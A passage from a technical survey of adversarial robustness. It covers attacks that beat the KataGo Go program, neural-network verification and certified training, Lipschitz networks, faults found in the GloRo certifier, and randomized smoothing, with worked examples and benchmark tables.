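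Talluri describes a broader comparison, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, accuracy was lower than random guessing, even for models whose average had improved. This result must depend partly on which strengths the test includes, because any model fails if the changes are large enough. Talluri also cites work on updating a model as new attacks appear while preserving its robustness to old ones. The researchers tried more than 100 combinations of attacks, but the method guarantees nothing about kinds of attack the model wasn't trained on.

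### A superhuman Go program

An image budget is an artificial limit, and it is hard to know which changes a real attacker would make. In the board game Go, however, the rules define every allowed move. KataGo, a leading Go program, plays far better than any human, but researchers trained opponents that reliably beat it, even though those opponents lost to amateurs. They won mainly by getting KataGo to form a circular group of stones, which it misjudged as safe until they captured it.

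*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add positions from the attack to KataGo's training. The second was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the program and the attacker took turns learning to beat each other. The third was to train a new program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the convolutional design focused too much on local patterns.

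Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents against each defended program. The new opponents won 91% of games against the version trained on attack positions, 81% against the version given nine rounds of adversarial training, and 78% against the vision transformer.

As with image defences, the Go programs looked much more robust against old attacks than against new ones. The results also show that great average skill is not enough to prevent simple failures, even in a narrow game with fixed rules. They come from one game and closely related programs, so they do not prove that a robust Go program is impossible. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same circular trick, which suggests that the programs had learnt to handle particular positions without learning to judge circular groups in general.

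## Proof by computing bounds: verification, certified training and Lipschitz networks

An attack tries one altered input at a time, whereas a verifier is a program that covers all the allowed inputs at once. The verifier computes limits on the values inside the network, layer by layer, and finally a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If that bound is above zero, no change within the budget can change the predicted class.

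### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify on paper. Its neurons use ReLU, a common function in image classifiers that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.7

For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, both neurons give 0.5 and the margin is 0.3. Suppose an attacker may move each input by up to 0.1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries the resulting ranges through the network:

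1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
3. x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at least 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7.
4. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.3 and 0.7.
5. The margin is at least 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1 and at most 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7.

The lower bound is negative, so IBP cannot prove robustness, even though no attack exists. The bound combines the lowest values of h₁ and h₂, but the first requires x₂ = 0.6 and the second requires x₂ = 0.4, so no single input gives both.

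Linear bounds avoid this mistake because the verifier keeps each neuron as a formula in the inputs. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here, so h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 1. The x₂ terms cancel, and the margin is 2x₁ − 1.7. Its lowest value is +0.1, at x₁ = 0.9, so the answer is provably stable.

With a budget of ε, intervals give a lower bound of 0.3 − 4ε, and linear bounds give 0.3 − 2ε. IBP can therefore certify budgets only up to 0.075, half the true radius of 0.15.

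IBP is attractive because it is fast. If every input to a layer Wx + b lies within r of a centre c, the outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Computing these bounds through the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

### Undecided neurons and branching

Real networks are harder to verify because some neurons have input ranges that include both negative and positive values. ReLU then has a kink inside the range, and no single formula of the form az + b describes it. The verifier encloses it between two straight lines instead. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0,

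αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. These lines leave some slack, as a network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows:

margin = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2. With α = ¼, the lower line for ReLU(x − 0.5) is (x − 0.5)/4. Putting both into the formula gives a lower bound of −0.15, and no other α gives a better one.

The verifier can now split the problem at x = 0. If x is negative, both ReLUs give zero and the margin is 0.6. If x is positive, ReLU(x) is x, and choosing α = ½ for the other neuron gives a lower bound of 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. Both bounds are positive, which proves the answer stable.

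In branch and bound, the verifier first computes bounds. Where they are inconclusive, it splits an undecided neuron into its two cases and repeats the process until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The number of cases can double with every split, so 40 undecided neurons could require more than a trillion cases.

### Why complete verification is hard

Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one may return "unknown". Interval and linear bounds are incomplete on their own. Linear bounds become complete if the verifier branches over every undecided neuron and accounts for the condition in each case, such as x ≥ 0.

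According to Brau and colleagues, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. A classic example is 3-SAT, which asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C".

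A ReLU network can encode such a list. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 for the only combination that breaks the clause (A and B false, C true) and 0 for the others. An attacker could choose values between 0 and 1, so the network includes the term ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) for each variable, which is zero only if A is 0 or 1. None of these terms can be negative, so their sum reaches zero only when the input satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

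The theorem concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

### How far verifiers have come

Researchers compare their verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, a competition that began in 2020. In 2025, seven tools competed on hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the scores on each of the 16 main benchmarks so that the best tool got 100.

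| Tool | Score (maximum 1,600) | Properties reported as proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 |

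The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branching, searches for the values of α that give the best bounds, and runs on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this approach. SobolBox instead samples inputs and refines the most extreme results, so the properties it reports as proved have not actually been proved. The next VNN-COMP contest was scheduled for July 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

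The networks in the contest were small by current standards. The CIFAR-100 classifiers had up to 3.8 million parameters. An optional track included two CIFAR-10 vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, clean accuracy of about 60% and a perturbation budget of only 1/255. The same track had a 138-million-parameter ImageNet network, but some of its verification problems allowed changes to only one pixel. Another benchmark tested whether an indoor-scene classifier gave the same answer when the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

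### Training networks that a computer can verify

Ordinary adversarially trained networks are hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer network with over 10 million parameters against PGD on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 72.4%, but a branch-and-bound verifier that ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test images certified none of them. The network may well be robust on most images, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time.

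Certified training makes the proof easier by including the bounds in the training loss. IBP training computes an interval for every class score, then calculates the worst-case loss from the lower bound for the right class and the upper bounds for all the others. Suppose the right class has a score between 2 and 4 and its only rival has a score between 1 and 3. The worst-case scores are 2 and 3, which give a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.31 for the middle values of 3 and 2. Developers usually start with a perturbation budget of zero and raise it gradually.

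Several methods build on IBP:

- **CROWN-IBP** uses intervals for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the final scores.
- **SABR** first runs PGD to find a bad point within the budget, and then applies IBP only to a small box around that point.
- **MTL-IBP** mixes the loss from an attack with the loss from intervals: (1 − τ)·L_PGD + τ·L_IBP.

For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, Mao and colleagues got the best results from MTL-IBP with τ = 0.01, so the interval loss had a weight of 1%. On MNIST at 0.3, the best τ was 0.5.

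IBP and CROWN-IBP train on an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while the training loss in SABR and MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst case. The final guarantee is still valid because it comes from a verifier that checks the trained network with sound bounds.

Certified training can be used for control programs as well as classifiers. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues trained control programs that they could verify for input changes up to nine times as large as they could for programs trained with standard reinforcement learning.

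### Why looser bounds often train better

Mao and colleagues report that training methods with tighter bounds often do worse than plain intervals, even though their loss is closer to the true worst case. Researchers have attributed this to the shape of the loss. With tighter relaxations, a small change in the parameters can make the loss jump or change sharply, which makes it hard to minimise by following gradients.

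IBP training also changes the network so that intervals approximate its output range well. Researchers measure this by dividing the width of the true output range by the width of the interval range. In the two-neuron example, the true margin ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 but the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7, so the ratio is 0.5. It would be 1 if the two neurons reached their lowest values at the same input. IBP training raises the ratio, but restricts the network by discouraging neurons from responding to the same input in opposite directions.

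This restriction may explain why SABR and MTL-IBP do well with small budgets. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest ratios, close to zero in the best cases. With larger budgets the pattern was much less clear, and loosening the restriction too far could lower certified accuracy.

### What CTBench found

Published comparisons of certified training had been unreliable because each team used its own verifier, time limit and training schedule. Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same network design and verifier and tuned each one carefully. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs had handled batch statistics during training. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10, where standard training reached 91.3% clean accuracy:

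| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7% | about 0% | 72.4% | 78.7% | about 0% | 35.9% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.1% | 57.3% | 48.3% | 32.6% | 32.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 65.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% | 36.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 54.3% | 35.4% | 36.0% |

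At a budget of 2/255, MTL-IBP raised certified accuracy by 8 points over plain IBP and clean accuracy by 11. At 8/255, it improved clean accuracy but barely raised certified accuracy. Much of the progress that earlier papers had reported at large budgets came from poorly tuned baselines. In published results on MNIST at 0.3, IBP had 8% more certified errors than the best method, but the difference fell to 2.5% after equal tuning.

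CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds helped slightly at 2/255 but hurt at 8/255. They also helped on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, so looser bounds are not always better for training.

For the certified networks at 8/255, certified and attacked accuracy differ by less than one point, so any larger improvement in certified accuracy has to come from better networks rather than a better verifier. At 2/255, a better verifier could add a little more, up to just over three points for MTL-IBP.

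The certified networks were easier to verify because few of their neurons were undecided. In sampling at a budget of 2/255, only 1% to 1.5% of neurons switched between zero and positive output. The methods also tended to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six networks failed certification on 452 of the 10,000 test digits. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been zero.

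Networks with certified training were more robust than standard ones to some accidental damage, such as noise, blur and pixelation, but less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. Adversarial training has a similar weakness, as it lowered accuracy on foggy images.

Larger images and networks are a bigger obstacle. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the time and memory needed to propagate bounds make these methods impractical for complex networks or high-dimensional data. Intervals also suit only ℓ∞ budgets, which give each pixel value its own range. An ℓ2 budget of 1 lets an attacker put the entire change into any one pixel value, so intervals would have to let every pixel value vary over its full range at once.

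### The Lipschitz certificate

For ℓ2 budgets, a developer can instead limit how strongly the whole network amplifies any change. A network F that turns an input into a list of class scores is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

With L = 1, the scores never move further than the input does. The certificate follows in three steps:

1. If the input changes by δ, the list of scores changes by some Δ with ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.
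2. The margin between the predicted class y and another class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. For a given length of Δ, this change is largest when the two scores move equally far in opposite directions, and then it is √2 · ‖Δ‖₂.
3. The margin can therefore fall by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, and the answer cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ < margin / (L√2).

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives "ship" a score of 3.0 and its closest rival 2.5, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354, which is about 90 on the 0 to 255 scale. The calculation needs only the scores the network already produces, so certification takes almost no extra computation.

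A large margin is little evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

The developer must also train the network to have large margins. One way is to use a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin exceeds L√2·ε and otherwise equals the shortfall. For ε = 36/255 and L = 1, the loss reaches zero at a margin of about 0.2.

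### Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. ReLU has a constant of 1. For a layer Wx + b, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, called its spectral norm. In an ordinary network, this product is usually far larger than the true constant, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. For example, twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 3,300.

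Orthogonal matrices solve this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Their Lipschitz constant is 1, so multiplying the constants of orthogonal layers doesn't loosen the bound. ReLU can shorten vectors because it replaces negative numbers with zero, so many Lipschitz networks instead use functions that only sort values or take their absolute values.

Developers keep the matrices orthogonal in several ways. They can add a penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix, but this only brings W close to orthogonal. A stricter method computes W from free parameters θ by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as

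W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

For a two-by-two matrix, this formula gives a rotation. Training can choose any angle, but it can never produce a matrix that stretches anything. However, the developer has to recompute the formula throughout training. A third method changes the optimiser so that every update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Brau and colleagues show that randomized smoothing, which certifies a classifier by sampling noisy inputs, also enforces a Lipschitz bound.

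### Why standard attention is not Lipschitz

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent vision models, do not fit this scheme. Their attention layers replace each token, a list of numbers representing a word or image patch, with a weighted average of tokens. The weights depend on products of the tokens, so the layer's sensitivity grows with the size of its input.

Suppose every token is a single number, and a token q attends to two others with the values s and −s. Their weights are proportional to e^(qs) and e^(−qs), so the output is s · tanh(qs). At q = 0, the slope is s², so a small change in q changes the output by about 100 times as much when s = 10, and 10,000 times as much when s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant L holds for all inputs.

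Researchers have tried replacing the dot products in transformer attention with distances between tokens, but the Lipschitz bound then gets worse as the sequence gets longer. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt and billion-parameter networks

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most a few tens of millions of parameters and gained little from being made larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a design that scales to 2 billion parameters. It borrows ideas from recent vision models but uses neither attention nor convolutions.

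A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the picture. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its grid has a single nonzero weight of +1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the picture. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. To make the network nonlinear, it takes the absolute value of part of the results.

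The optimiser updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is small. Computing exp(A) exactly would be slow, so Hu and colleagues use the first terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … and replace the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the data.

On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters, trained partly on generated images, had 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting on a small dataset.

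The ImageNet results show more clearly what size contributes. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues from the background section, and LiResNet is an earlier Lipschitz network:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
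| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The largest LipNeXt network beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. With generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of it in certified accuracy despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters. Size seems to matter more at the much larger budget of ε = 1. A separately trained 2-billion-parameter network reached 22.4% certified accuracy but only 41.0% clean accuracy, while LiResNet reached 14.2% certified accuracy.

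These budgets are small for large images. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 spreads the change evenly, each value moves by less than a tenth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Even with ε = 1, each value moves by about two thirds of a step.

### Faults in the programs that compute the proofs

A certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, but the program that computes it can have bugs and rounds its results. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in GloRo, a well-known certifier for Lipschitz networks.

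One bug was in GloRo's calculation of the Lipschitz constant for layers with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST network with no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. GloRo then computed a constant that was far too small and gave the network a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified digits, so its true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. A dishonest developer could have published such a network with a certificate that looked excellent.

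Another bug made GloRo certify any input whose class scores were all equal, at any budget, although a margin of zero should certify nothing. An attacker who knows the network can find such inputs by following gradients. The third fault came from rounding. When the weights were tiny, the computed Lipschitz constant became zero, as if no change to the input could affect the scores.

GloRo also has a weakness in its design. To estimate how much a matrix M stretches vectors, it uses power iteration, which starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, and measures how much M stretches the result. The estimate approaches the true value from below. Since the certificate divides by L, an estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM and approaches the true value from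 above. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, the true value is 2, and the two methods give:

| Repetitions | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping power iteration at 1.581 would make the certified radius 26% too large, whereas stopping Gram iteration early is safe because it only makes the radius too small.

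Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets its mathematical specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. The extra rigour lowered certified accuracy only slightly. On an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, the certifier certified 95.74% of the digits, compared with 95.76% for GloRo. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.141, or about 36/255, certified accuracy was 35.95%, 0.22 points lower than with GloRo.

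The verified certifier handles only simple networks, however. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 57.7%, and computing its Lipschitz bounds took hours, though certifying each answer afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The proof also assumes a few standard mathematical facts, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

No such check exists for LipNeXt. Its developers trained it in bfloat16, a number format with a relative rounding error of up to about 0.4%, and used an approximate update for the matrices. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. Small errors can add up in a deep network. If each of 32 layers had a constant of 1.004 instead of 1, the constant for the whole network could be almost 14% higher than the assumed 1. This is only an illustration,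 since nobody has reported LipNeXt's actual error.

Rounding also affected results at VNN-COMP, where some counterexamples violated the property on one type of hardware but not on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA, while α,β-CROWN still had none. Such counts can be too low, because a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

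The competition therefore includes some problems with known answers, such as 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas. In the longer term, Kaulen and colleagues want verifiers to produce a written proof for every property they report as proved. A much simpler program could then check each proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

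## Proof by sampling: randomized smoothing

A verifier has to follow a network layer by layer, which limits it to small or specially built networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. A developer can turn any classifier, called the base classifier, into a "smoothed" classifier, which returns the answer the base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to an image. A small change to the image hardly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it hardly changes how often the base classifier gives each answer. From how often the most common answer appears, the developer can work out how large a change it would take to alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

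### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. To certify one image, the developer goes through four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise of strength σ to each, and run the base classifier on them. The commonest answer becomes the candidate.
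2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get the candidate answer.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. The chance that the bound is too high is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is ½ or less, abstain. Otherwise return the answer with the ℓ2 radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function.

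The second step needs new copies because an answer that happens to win a small sample tends to look more popular than it is.

Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the base classifier labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "ship". The lower bound is then 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the certified radius is about 1.16. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may be as fragile as before.

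A finite sample also caps the radius. If all n copies agree, the best available lower bound is α^(1/n), which is always below 1. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Even a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, which no attack can change, gets a certified radius of only 1.91 from 100,000 noisy copies of an input.

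Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so the share of test images that pass is only an estimate of certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that, for a score of 49% on 500 images, puts the true certified accuracy on those images at 48.0% or higher, with 99.9% confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty, since a sample of 500 has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

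Answering without a certificate takes far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close when it used 100 copies per image, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can use a change slightly smaller than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain, but such a change cannot make another answer win.

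### Why the radius holds

If an attack moves the image by δ, the distribution of its noisy copies also shifts by δ. The developer knows only that the base classifier answers "ship" for at least a share p of the noisy copies of the original image. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the base classifier that fits this fact and loses the most "ship" votes after the shift.

By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, the worst base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with all its "truck" answers on the side towards which the attack moves the image. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the attack, the share of votes for "ship" is

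Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, "ship" keeps at least 91% of the votes under an attack of length 0.5 and at least 63% under one of length 1.

Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance from a picture to the nearest error, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), equals the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) when the error rate μ is 1 − p. Their formula was exact for linear classifiers but only approximate for deep networks. In smoothing, a linear base classifier is the worst case, so the formula gives a guarantee for the smoothed version of any network.

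Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone. For any change longer than the certified radius, some base classifier with the same votes gives a smoothed answer that flips. A particular smoothed classifier can still be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, and the base classifier answers "truck" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "ship" everywhere else. With noise of σ = 1, "ship" gets 54% of the votes at zero and more everywhere else, so no attack can change the smoothed answer, but the certified radius at zero is only 0.1.

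With more than two classes, the full theorem also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's probability:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Developers usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which gives the simpler formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this wastes information when no class has a majority. If the leading class has a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.20, the simpler formula certifies nothing, while the full formula certifies a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5.

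### The earlier route through differential privacy

The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. A random computation on a database is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds enough noise inside the network that, for any two images x and x′ within the budget and any set S of outputs,

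P( A(x) in S ) ≤ e^β · P( A(x′) in S ) + γ

where A is the noisy network and β and γ are small numbers that depend on the noise. An attack can then lower the leading class's average score p_A to no less than (p_A − γ)/e^β, and raise a rival's score p_B to no more than e^β·p_B + γ. The answer is stable if the first number is larger than the second.

This argument is valid but loose. For the ship example, with p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, it gives a radius of about 0.28, less than a quarter of the radius from Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

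Lecuyer and colleagues produced the first certified model for ImageNet. Retraining a large network with noise would have taken a lot of computation, so they added the noise to a small separate network trained to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of an existing classifier. The combined model had 60% certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1.

### Diffusion models as denoisers

Smoothing works only if the base classifier recognises very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same Gaussian noise used in smoothing, so their method combines training on altered data with a proof. Many later methods changed the training so that the base classifier would label more of the noisy copies correctly.

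*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it still applies when the denoiser is treated as part of that classifier. At first the results were poor, with 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, against 49% for Cohen and colleagues' network.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. They looked up the step of the diffusion process at which the noise is as strong as σ, had the model estimate the clean picture in one go, and passed the estimate to a standard classifier. These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets:

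| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best later network trained on noise | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 57.0% (68.0%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% (57.0%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 39.8% (49.8%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% (49.8%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

At a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter Lipschitz network certified 22.4% of ImageNet images, less than half as many as the denoiser. The comparison is not quite even because the classifier behind the denoiser was trained on additional images and its guarantee is only probabilistic.

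The diffusion purifiers from the section on attacks classify the result of a single random run. In randomized smoothing, the developer takes a vote over thousands of random runs and proves a limit on how far any attack within a given radius can shift the vote. Later attacks within that radius therefore can't lower the certified accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the denoiser reached 63.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 43%. Training the classifier further on denoised pictures raised this to 65.5%. A smaller classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% without the further training and 63.8% with it, so extra data accounts for little of the final result. At a radius of 1, though, their best network reached only 36.4%, below the 39.8% of the best earlier one.

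The denoiser is no longer ahead at large radii because certifying them requires heavy noise, which can hide what the picture shows. The diffusion model then fills in plausible content that may belong to another class. The usual many-step process made this worse, since each step adds new noise and made-up detail. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to spot pictures that have lost their original class, and leaves them out of further training. It reports better certified accuracy than earlier denoising methods at every radius tested.

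### Choosing the noise for each image or pixel

The developer's main choice is the strength of the noise. Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show why one setting cannot suit every purpose:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
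| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius, which is about 3.8σ for 100,000 copies. Strong noise also shrinks decision regions, a problem that *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes. Suppose a class occupies only the stretch from −1 to 1 on a line. With σ = 0.5, an input in the middle gets 95% of the votes for that class. With σ = 1.5, it gets only 49.5%, and the smoothed classifier no longer predicts that class anywhere.

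Ideally, images near a boundary would get weak noise and the others strong noise. But if σ depends on the image, an attacker who changes the image may also change σ, and the proof fails. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. To guarantee this, they use a second smoothed classifier to pick σ from a short list, and certify its choice too. If that choice is stable within 0.6 and the main answer within 0.8, the final radius is 0.6, and the two chances of a wrong certificate add up.

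Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input, this method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and by 20.0% at 0.75. On ImageNet, the gain was 17.1% at a radius of 1. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%. The second classifier adds about 60% to the computation for each answer.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the noise between pixels instead. If pixel i gets noise σᵢ times as strong as standard noise, and the standard formula gives a radius R, the guarantee covers every change δ with

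√( Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < R

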